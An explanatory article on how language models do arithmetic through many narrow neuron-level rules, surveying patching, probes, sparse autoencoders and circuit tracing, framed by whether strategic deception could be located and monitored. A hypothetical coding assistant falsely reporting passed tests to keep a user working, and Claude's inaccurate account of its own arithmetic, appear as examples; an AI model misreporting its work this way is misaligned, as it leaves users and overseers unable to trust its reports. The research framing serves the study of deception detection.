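# Bags of heuristics in language models, and whether deceptive behavior can be located inside them

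## What a bag of heuristics is, and how researchers look for the parts behind a behavior

A bag of heuristics is a way of computing an answer by adding up the outputs of many narrow rules, none of which solves the problem alone. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used the term in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to describe what they found when they analyzed how four large language models do arithmetic. If a model adds numbers through hundreds of small rules, it might also deceive through hundreds of small tendencies, none of which looks like deception. That would undermine one hope for catching a deceptive model, which is to find the part of the network responsible and monitor it, because there would be no such part.

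### From a text to the next token

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a text and gives every possible next token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) a score called a logit. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The system uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model has a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token of the text. The vector starts as a stored entry for that token, called its embedding, and changes as each layer reads from it and adds a result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

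Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head can copy something about the 226 in "226 − 68 =" to the position of the equals sign, where the answer has to appear. The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the residual stream at one position. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the stream at that position. It then multiplies its own fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

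Since everything enters the stream by addition, its final state is a sum. Write $h_0$ for the embedding, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ for what the attention heads and the MLP of layer $k$ add. After $L$ layers the stream holds

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k).$$

To get the logit of a token $t$, the model multiplies $h_L$ by a fixed vector $u_t$ belonging to that token, and the multiplication carries through the sum:

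$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (u_t \cdot a_k + u_t \cdot m_k).$$

Each $m_k$ is itself a sum over neurons, so we can ask how much one neuron added to the logit of "158". A thousand small additions can raise the logit as much as one large one.

The formula leaves out a normalization step, which rescales the stream before each reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats this step as a reweighting of the contributions for any fixed input. More seriously, the contributions add at the end but are not independent. A neuron in layer 20 computes its activation from a stream that nineteen earlier layers have altered, so removing an early part also changes what later parts write.

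### Tables, rules and procedures

Suppose a program must determine whether a whole number is divisible by 6. It could use a lookup table that stores the answer for every number from 0 to 999. The table is always correct within that range but has no entry for larger numbers such as 1,002.

An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer for every input of a stated kind. For example, one algorithm for testing whether a whole number is divisible by 6 checks that the last digit is even and that the digits add up to a multiple of 3, and answers yes only if both are true. This works for whole numbers of any length.

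A heuristic is a narrow rule that responds to one pattern in the input and favors certain outputs, without solving the whole task. "If the last digit is even, lean towards yes" is a heuristic. It leans the right way on 12 and the wrong way on 14. In a bag of heuristics the separate contributions of such rules add up to the answer, with no fixed order of steps. Here is a small bag for the same task:

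- Add 1 point if the last digit is even.
- Add 2 points if every digit is 0, 3, 6 or 9.
- Add 2 points if the last two digits are 12, 24, 48, 72 or 84.

The program answers yes when a number scores 3 points or more. It gets 36, 39, 48 and 306 right. It wrongly accepts 112 because 112 ends in 12, and it wrongly rejects 78 because only the first rule applies. More rules would fix these errors but might introduce others.

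The algorithm and the bag both use the even-digit test, but they combine it with other rules differently. The algorithm requires two checks that together give the exact answer, while the bag adds up points from rules that happen to cover most cases. In a transformer, the points would be additions to the logits of "yes" and "no", and each rule could be implemented in a neuron. Nikankin and colleagues place their models' arithmetic between the table and the algorithm, as neither memorization nor a robust general procedure. All three methods may give the same answers on the numbers people usually ask about, so telling them apart requires either testing unusual inputs or examining the model's internals.

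### Finding the parts that matter

A component is any part of the network on which a researcher can intervene, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. The search for the components behind a behavior commonly begins with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026), written for non-experts, gives an example. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which yields "Paris", and saves the activations. A second run, on "The Colosseum is in", yields "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the corresponding activation from the first run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Repeating the third run at different layers and positions shows where in the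 network that information is found.

What activation patching finds depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that swapping in an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would locate where the model stores the language of the text, not where it recalls the city. Patching also misses components that treat both prompts alike. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the components that handle the two names but misses those that determine that the answer is a country. A positive result therefore applies only to one contrast, on the prompts tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions about the same model.

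The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a working prompt into a broken one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying it the other way tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting either the head or the neuron ruins the completion, so both are necessary. If the prompt is instead two random words, restoring the neuron's activation brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still missing.

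Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over a set of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. If the behavior breaks, the component mattered to something in the prompt, but that could be the grammar or the language rather than the behavior under study. If nothing breaks, the component may still have helped produce the behavior, because other components sometimes compensate for its loss.

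After testing components one by one, researchers collect the important ones into a circuit, a subset of components that reproduces most of the model's behavior on one task. Faithfulness measures how well it does so. It is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps when the researcher ablates everything outside it. Nikankin and colleagues calculate it as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)},$$

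where $NL$ is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit, $c$ is the circuit, $M$ the whole model, and $\emptyset$ the model with every component set to its average. If the whole model scores 1.0, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the circuit 0.84, faithfulness is 0.64 / 0.8, or 80%.

High faithfulness shows that the chosen components are nearly enough to reproduce the model's performance on these prompts, by this measure. It doesn't show how they compute the answer, or whether a smaller set would have done as well. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behavior, though they cite no measurements for that range, and that components outside the circuit may handle the edge cases. To find a circuit for a task, researchers average each component's score over many prompts, so they can miss a component that is decisive on a few prompts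 but does nothing on the rest.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the activation's numbers to separate, say, true statements from false ones. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may not use what the probe picks up, and the probe may be detecting something that only accompanies the property. One safeguard that Barez and colleagues describe is to train a second probe on random labels. If it scores nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Another is to erase the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's behavior changes. A change is evidence that the model uses the information, but the absence of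 one is inconclusive because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Probes require the researcher to name the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not. They answer a practical difficulty, which is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation $h$ as a sum of a few of them. Training minimizes

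$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active and $D$ turns that list back into an activation. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many entries at once. People or automated systems then inspect the texts on which an entry is active and give it a meaning. An entry with its meaning is a feature. A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation: it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input through a sparse list of features, so that a researcher can follow what the layer does as well as what it holds.

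A feature that fires on texts about one subject shows that the dictionary has isolated a pattern, but not that the model computes with that pattern or that another dictionary would contain it. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. A feature can also fail to fire on some cases that fit its pattern. For example, a feature for words beginning with S may not fire on "short" because a more specific feature for that word fires instead. Transcoders also lose part of the computation. When researchers replaced all the MLP outputs of an 18-layer model with reconstructions from cross-layer transcoders, a variant whose features can write to several later layers, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's for only about half of the prompts.

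Steering tests whether a direction or feature affects a model's behavior by adding it to the activations, or subtracting it, and observing the output. To find a refusal direction, researchers commonly take the average activation over prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average over prompts that it answers. If adding the resulting direction produces refusals, the direction can influence refusal. The model may still have other mechanisms for refusing, and adding the same direction may not work on another kind of prompt.

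Patching a direction can change a model's output even if the model doesn't use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this happens. The patched direction can be a blend of two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the prompts but has no effect downstream, and another that can change the output. Patching the blend carries the difference between the prompts from the first direction into the second. The output then changes, so the experiment appears to have found the mechanism.

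### What counts as strategic deception

A system deceives strategically when it misleads someone in a way that depends on what it represents about the facts, the other party and the consequences. A system represents something, in this sense, when it carries information about that thing and the information shapes its output. Neither definition requires the system to be conscious.

A user asks a programming assistant whether the software tests passed, when two failed. The assistant says that they passed. This is an error if the assistant misread the log, and a hallucination if it never ran the tests and made up a plausible result. It is sycophancy if the user had remarked that the tests surely passed, and training has pushed the assistant towards agreeing with users whatever the log contains. It is strategic deception if the assistant registers that tests failed and that the user cannot see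 the log, and gives the false answer because a true one would lead the user to stop the work.

All four cases produce the same sentence, but their outputs differ when the circumstances change. If the user has access to the log, the strategic deceiver reports the failures, while the sycophantic model keeps agreeing. A model trained to call the sky green in every conversation says something false without deceiving strategically, because its output doesn't depend on the listener or the consequences. A detector of false statements would flag all of these cases. To single out strategic deception, a detector has to pick up the output's dependence on the facts, the listener and the consequences.

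Many components could each contribute a little every time such a behavior occurs. Different sets of components could also produce it in different situations, such as when a user asks about failed tests and when the model is bargaining over a price.

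## How language models answer arithmetic questions with many small rules

Arithmetic is a convenient test case because every question has one right answer, and a model could find it with a table, an algorithm or heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues studied Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. "8B" means eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers gave the models no extra training in arithmetic and no worked examples.

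Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=", and the model had to produce the whole answer as its next token. It could do this because these models store every whole number up to some limit as one token. The limit is 1,000 in Llama3-8B, so "158" has a single logit that many neurons can raise. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model storing numbers digit by digit might work differently, since the methods people use also depend on separating the digits.

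The four models differ widely in accuracy. When the operands (the two input numbers) lie between 0 and 300, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions right. Pythia-6.9B gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, and GPT-J gets 23% and 9%. Both do better at division, but division only requires the whole-number part of the result, which is 0 in half of the problems. Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama3-8B and found similar results in the other three models, with the closest match in Llama3-70B.

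### Which layers do the work

To find the parts involved, the researchers patched one attention head or MLP at a time, taking the replacement activation from a random other prompt. For "226 − 68 =", the other prompt might be "21 + 17 =". If the patched component matters, the right answer (158) should become less likely and the answer to the other prompt (38) more likely. The score combines the two effects:

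$$E = \frac{u + d}{2} - 1,$$

where $u$ is the factor by which patching multiplies the probability of 38, and $d$ is the factor by which it divides the probability of 158. Suppose patching one MLP raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers that of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4. Then $u$ is 3 and $d$ is 2, so the score is 1.5. A patch that changes neither probability scores 0. Because the score measures relative changes, a tiny gain for an unlikely answer can count for a lot. The researchers averaged each component's score over 100 prompts per operator, using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

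In Llama3-8B, the MLPs had larger effects than the attention heads. The first MLP adds information about the operands at their positions. For example, one of its neurons responds to numbers above 100, and another to numbers near 17 or 170. A few attention heads copy information to the position of the equals sign. A head in layer 16 copies from the first operand, one in layer 15 from the second, and one in layer 2 from the operator. The MLPs in the last sixteen layers then turn this information into an answer.

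Results from linear probes are consistent with this account. Nikankin and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and position to pick the right answer out of 1,000 possibilities. The probes were highly accurate only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards.

The circuit's faithfulness averages 0.96 across the four operators. Addition, subtraction and division need only six attention heads each, while multiplication needs 20 to reach 0.90. The circuit at this stage still contains every MLP, so its high faithfulness shows only that arithmetic needs very few attention heads.

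### Two hundred neurons per layer

The researchers next patched the neurons of the late MLPs one at a time and found that most had almost no effect. Faithfulness remained high when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of the last sixteen layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their averages. That makes 3,200 neurons for each operator. Any two operators share about 2,200 of these, or 52 to 56% of the neurons selected for at least one of the two.

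Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, ran the opposite test on Llama3-8B. They zeroed the 320 neurons with the largest patching scores for addition, about a tenth as many, and accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.3%. Zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. The selected neurons are therefore necessary for addition, but this test doesn't show that they are sufficient.

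No single neuron adds or subtracts, but the bag of heuristics can still be located. Switching off a known set of a few hundred neurons would disable addition in Llama3-8B. A mechanism can therefore consist of many small parts and still occupy a small, identifiable share of the network.

### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

Nikankin and colleagues call the fixed vector that a neuron adds to the residual stream its value. A second fixed vector, its key, determines which inputs make it fire, because the neuron multiplies the stream by its key to get its activation. (Neurons in the Llama models combine two products to get the activation, but they still write a single value.)

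This suggests two measurements. The researchers recorded each neuron's activation for every pair of operands, which gives a map of the problems on which it fires. They also multiplied its value by the vector of each number token, which gives the answers whose logits it raises. In many neurons the two results fit together:

- A neuron in layer 31 fires on additions with results between about 240 and 270. The tokens it raises most are 254, 255, 253 and 256.
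- A neuron in layer 29 fires on subtractions whose result is divisible by 8, and raises 192, 384, 288 and 576.
- A neuron in layer 30 fires on subtractions in which both operands are the same, and raises 0.
- Another neuron in layer 30 fires on multiplications that involve multiples of 13, and raises 585, 936, 546 and 637.

Nikankin and colleagues call these direct heuristics, because the neuron directly raises the plausible answers. An indirect heuristic depends on only one operand, and its value often holds information for later layers instead of answer tokens. For example, one neuron in layer 16 fires on subtractions whose second operand ends in 8. The last digit of one operand can't determine the result, so this neuron can help only if a later part of the model combines its output with other information.

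The researchers inspected the maps and listed the types of rules they found. Some rules apply when an operand or the result falls in a certain range, has a certain remainder after division, or matches a digit pattern such as "6 in the tens place". Another type applies when the operands are identical, and another, used only for division, applies when the result belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers.

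An automated procedure then compared each neuron with each rule. Suppose that $k$ prompts fit the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180". For each possible prompt, the procedure multiplies the neuron's activation by the logit that its value gives to the right answer. It then takes the $k$ prompts with the highest products. If $H$ is the set of prompts that fit the rule and $N$ the neuron's top $k$, the match is

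$$\text{score} = \frac{|H \cap N|}{k}.$$

A neuron gets a rule's label if its score for that rule is at least 0.6, so up to 40% of the neuron's strongest prompts can fall outside the rule. One neuron can have several labels. The researchers chose the threshold as a compromise between false and missed matches, after estimating by hand how many of each different values produced. For indirect heuristics, the procedure uses the activation alone.

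By this procedure, 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator implement at least one heuristic, so people can describe most of these neurons, at least roughly, with simple patterns. But the percentage depends heavily on the list of rules. The remainder rules alone come in 83 versions for each number they apply to, and a longer list gives a neuron more chances to match something. Du and colleagues applied the same threshold with only three kinds of rule, for the ones, tens and hundreds digits of the result, and could label only 66 of their 320 neurons.

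The remaining 9% of neurons in the original study fire in patterns the researchers could not identify. These neurons might follow rules that nobody listed, or do something other than follow rules of this kind. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their approach, because people chose the rule types and may have imposed their own categories on the model.

### Working out 226 − 68

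Nikankin and colleagues show three neurons that fire on the prompt "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. One, in layer 24, fires when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of those answers. Another fires when the result ends in 8. The third implements an indirect heuristic and fires when the second operand leaves a remainder of 5 to 25 when divided by 50, as 68 does with a remainder of 18.

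The two rules about the result narrow the candidates to 158, 168 and 178. One more rule is enough to decide between them. For illustration, suppose that another neuron raises numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The researchers looked for remainder rules of this form, but they don't show one for this prompt. If each rule gives one point to every answer that fits it, the vote looks like this:

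| Answer | Between 150 and 180 (reported) | Ends in 8 (reported) | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 (illustrative) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, although each rule also fits other answers. A small lead can produce a confident answer because the formula that turns logits into probabilities is exponential. If each point added 2 to the logit, 158 would be $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as 168. In the real model, far more than three neurons contribute, and by different amounts.

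The example doesn't explain how the model combines the two operands. A neuron can't respond to results between 150 and 180 unless its input already combines them in some way. It has to fire on both 226 − 68 and 300 − 142, though the numbers have little in common. Applying a rule about the result therefore involves part of the subtraction, and some researchers argue that the model does this part with a trigonometric procedure.

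### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether the labels describe what the neurons contribute by removing one rule at a time from Llama3-8B. They set every neuron with a given label to zero, then ran 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the prompts that fit fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still answered 56% of these prompts correctly in addition, 64% in subtraction, 80% in multiplication and 78% in division, although these four figures imply an average drop closer to 25 points. On the prompts that didn't fit, it still answered 86 to 91% correctly.

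The model can still answer correctly after losing a rule, partly because other rules still raise the score of the right answer. Removing one rule at a time therefore understates how much the answer depends on them together. Some neurons also fail to fire on prompts that fit their label, and removing them doesn't change the answers to those prompts.

So the researchers also removed several rules at once. For each prompt, they listed the rules that its numbers fit and zeroed the neurons that best matched those rules. For comparison, they removed the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit the prompt. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when the rules fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the prompt brought accuracy close to zero.

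Given only the numbers in a prompt, the labels predict which neurons the model needs to answer it. This is the study's best evidence that the rules combine to produce the answer. The test is partly circular, though, because the matching procedure had already selected neurons for raising the right answer on prompts of that type. It also can't show that the neurons act independently. The indirect heuristics imply at least some order, since later parts of the model have to use their output, although Nikankin and colleagues call the combination unordered.

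In the experiment, the computation of each answer is spread over many neurons, and which neurons contribute depends partly on the numbers. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 matters to 226 − 68, which is 158, but should not matter to 226 − 168, which is 58. A neuron for results ending in 8 should matter to both.

Removing neurons can only disrupt an answer, so Du and colleagues tried to change answers to ones they chose. For example, they tried to make Llama3-8B answer 137 instead of 136 to "120 + 16 =". They first trained a linear classifier to read the digits of the result from the activations of their 320 neurons, with over 90% accuracy. This shows that the neurons together encode the digits, even though few of them matched a digit rule individually. They used the classifier's weights to rank the neurons for each digit. They then set the top 50 neurons for "ends in 6" to zero and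 the top 50 for "ends in 7" to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

Across all pairs of digits, the last digit changed as intended in 81.4% of cases. The rate was 68.1% for the tens digit but only 39.0% for the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons. It also varied between pairs. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. The same technique corrected 213 of 388 additions in which the model had got the last digit wrong. These results tie particular neurons to particular digits much more closely than a drop in accuracy could. The technique worked less well in other models, changing the last digit as intended in 49.4% of cases in Llama3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama3-70B.

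### Why the sum sometimes comes out wrong

To test whether wrong answers arise because too few rules apply to a prompt, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that matched the prompts it got wrong, but the neurons' total contribution to the logit of the right answer was slightly smaller. The researchers conclude that the model fails mainly because its rules add too little to that logit, for example when a neuron doesn't fire on a prompt that fits its rule.

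The evidence for this is modest because the difference is small and comes from only 100 prompts. The measure also counts what the neurons add to the right answer but ignores what they add to other answers. In the 226 − 68 example, 158 could receive all three of its points and still lose if other neurons gave four points to 168.

### How the rules develop in training

A model might use one method early in training and later replace it with another. Researchers can check this in Pythia-6.9B because copies saved during its training are public. Nikankin and colleagues analyzed copies at intervals of 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000 to the final model at step 143,000. The copy from step 23,000 was the earliest that they considered good enough at arithmetic.

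The neurons that implement heuristics in the final model came to do so gradually during training. Some other neurons had heuristics earlier in training and later lost them, but these neurons mattered less. The neurons that kept their heuristics to the end accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed at each stage. The researchers also repeated the experiment of removing the neurons whose heuristics fit each prompt. Accuracy dropped sharply at every stage, and it came close to zero when they removed 25 neurons per layer.

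Removing the heuristics should have done little harm if an unrelated algorithm had been producing the answers in the earlier copies, so Nikankin and colleagues consider such an algorithm unlikely. *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, by Deng et al., also finds that models build up shortcuts in multiplication, learning the simplest ones first. But Pythia-6.9B still gets most additions and nearly all subtractions wrong at the end of training, so its history can't rule out that a more capable model replaces some of its early rules with a better method.

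### The same problem in symbols, words and code

All of these experiments presented arithmetic in bare symbols, but a model's accuracy on the same problem can vary greatly with the format. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, answers 21.0% of multiplications correctly in symbols, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as Python code. It might use different neurons for each format, or it might use the same neurons but fail to activate them properly in some formats.

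Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested these explanations on three Llama models with one to eight billion parameters. They ranked neurons in the late layers by their effect on the answer, separately for each operator and format, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats. The overlap between formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. Ablating the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

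They then looked for problems that a model solved in code or in words but failed in symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, at the final position only. In Llama-3-8B, this corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions when the shared neurons came from the top 50 or so per layer. It corrected 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. For division, the rate was about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but it varied more when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none of the failures.

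Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than the use of a separate one. The experiment shows that these neurons can determine the answer in symbols when they receive the right activations, but it provides less evidence about where the failure began. The copied activations cover layer 16 to the end of the model, and a probe could already read the answer in most cases from layer 19. The transfer may therefore copy an answer that the successful run had already computed, which would repair the failed run even if the original mistake was in an earlier layer or an attention head.

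The researchers also asked whether a neuron follows the same kind of rule in each format. They used the matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues and grouped its rules into families, such as "range of the result" or "remainder of an operand". A neuron counted as an exact match if its family labels agreed in all three formats. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Operation | Shared neurons | Neurons with a label | Exact match in all formats | Expected by chance |
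|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 784 | 594 | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 803 | 761 | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 733 | 733 | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 768 | 424 | 24.8% | 2.1% |

The average exact match is 30.6%, which is far above chance but too low for each neuron to have a fixed role. Partial agreement is more common. For an average pair of formats, 75% of the families that a neuron has in either format appear in both. Some mismatches may come from the threshold, since a neuron that scores 0.61 in one format and 0.59 in another loses a label after a trivial change. However, agreement on the specific rule could be lower than 30.6%, because different rules can belong to the same family. For example, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 in symbols and between 240 and 270 in code would count as a match.

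About a fifth of the shared neurons got no label, roughly twice the share that Nikankin and colleagues left unlabeled. The researchers chose all three models because they store numbers up to 999 as single tokens, so the study doesn't test whether similar rules appear in models that split numbers into digits.

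## Whether the small rules are pieces of an algorithm

Nikankin and colleagues describe which results a neuron responds to, but not how the model combines the two operands beforehand. Other researchers have proposed that models rotate numbers around circles, work out the size of a sum separately from its last digit, or add each pair of digits separately. These proposals sound more like algorithms than a bag of heuristics does, but they may describe the same neurons.

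### A small network that adds by rotation

The idea of rotation comes from research on much smaller networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered small transformers trained only on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. They used 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

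They found that the network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $2\pi ka/113$, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go around the circle $k$ times. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles. Two sums that differ by 113 end up at the same angle, which is exactly what modular addition requires. Since the network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, it can combine them with standard identities such as

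$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

Every term is 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A candidate that is off by one gets 0.998 from frequency 1 but −0.61 from frequency 40. Adding the terms for several frequencies makes the right answer stand out, and the networks used between three and eight frequencies.

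The researchers confirmed the procedure by analyzing the weights and ablating frequencies. During training, the network first memorized the problems in its training data, then gradually formed the rotation procedure, and finally lost the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that accuracy on new problems jumps only in this last phase because the memorized answers interfere with the procedure until then. A network can therefore replace memorized answers with an algorithm. In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics throughout the part of training they examined.

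### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models trained on general text also add by rotation. They tested three models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, with some instructions in the prompt. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B did far worse in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, which used prompts without instructions and numbers up to 300.

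To find out how GPT-J represents numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark recorded the residual stream after the first layer for every number from 0 to 360. They found strong patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the stream also changes roughly along a straight line as the number grows. They put both kinds of pattern into one formula:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a), \qquad B(a) = \left(a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right).$$

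The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix $C$ turns the nine numbers in $B(a)$ into a vector in the residual stream. With a single period, this vector would trace a helix as $a$ increases, going around a circle while moving along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. Their description, like Nikankin and colleagues' list of rules, therefore depends on an assumption about what to look for.

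This is how rotation would add 36 and 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it shows about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are about 95 |

If the model stored angles exactly, the circle with period 100 would be enough to find a number's last two digits. But neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that circle, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94. Neighbors are easier to tell apart on the circle with period 10, where they are 36 degrees apart, and on the circle with period 2, where they are on opposite sides. The straight line distinguishes 95 from 195, which have the same position on all four circles.

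To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first operand in each prompt, then replaced the activation at that operand's position with the value their formula gives for the original operand. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21 at the best layer. Copying the model's own activation from the original prompt raised it by 8.34, so the helix reproduced 86% of the effect. A general-purpose statistical summary of the activation, also with nine dimensions, raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect.

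The helix did even better on subtraction, reaching 7.05 out of 7.45, but worse on some other tasks. On multiplication by 1.5, it reached 5.16 out of 7.86, while the general-purpose summary reached 6.65. GPT-J probably also represents numbers in other ways that matter for multiplication.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the steps of addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both operands to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer. When the researchers set all but 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, to their averages, the model could still complete 80% of the prompts.

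The researchers described the input to each of these neurons as a combination of linear and periodic functions of $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. When they replaced the real inputs with values from these formulas, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance, so the rest depends on something the formulas leave out.

The evidence is weakest at the central step, where the model combines two helices into one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities, but they could not isolate this computation. They accept that rotation could be one of several methods a model uses together. The helix for the sum also had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

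### One path for the size and one for the last digit

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced the same kind of addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Their method, which they introduce in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. It then produces a graph of how the features influence each other on one prompt. For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths:

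- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path determines the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed into a feature for adding such a pair. This feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table and feeds into a feature for sums that end in 5.

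The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't have to carry a 1 from the units to the tens, because its estimate of the sum is already based on the full numbers. The estimate can't be too rough, though. If it were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The graph contained a memorized result for the last digits, but no carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do arithmetic through a different process. If so, a model's description of its own method is weak evidence of the method it used.

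The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active outside ordinary arithmetic problems. It fires in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. It also fires in a journal citation, where the model has to work out the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

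This reuse makes the feature look like a step in a general method, but the feature covers only one pair of digits. The model would need 55 such features to cover every pair, even if order didn't matter.

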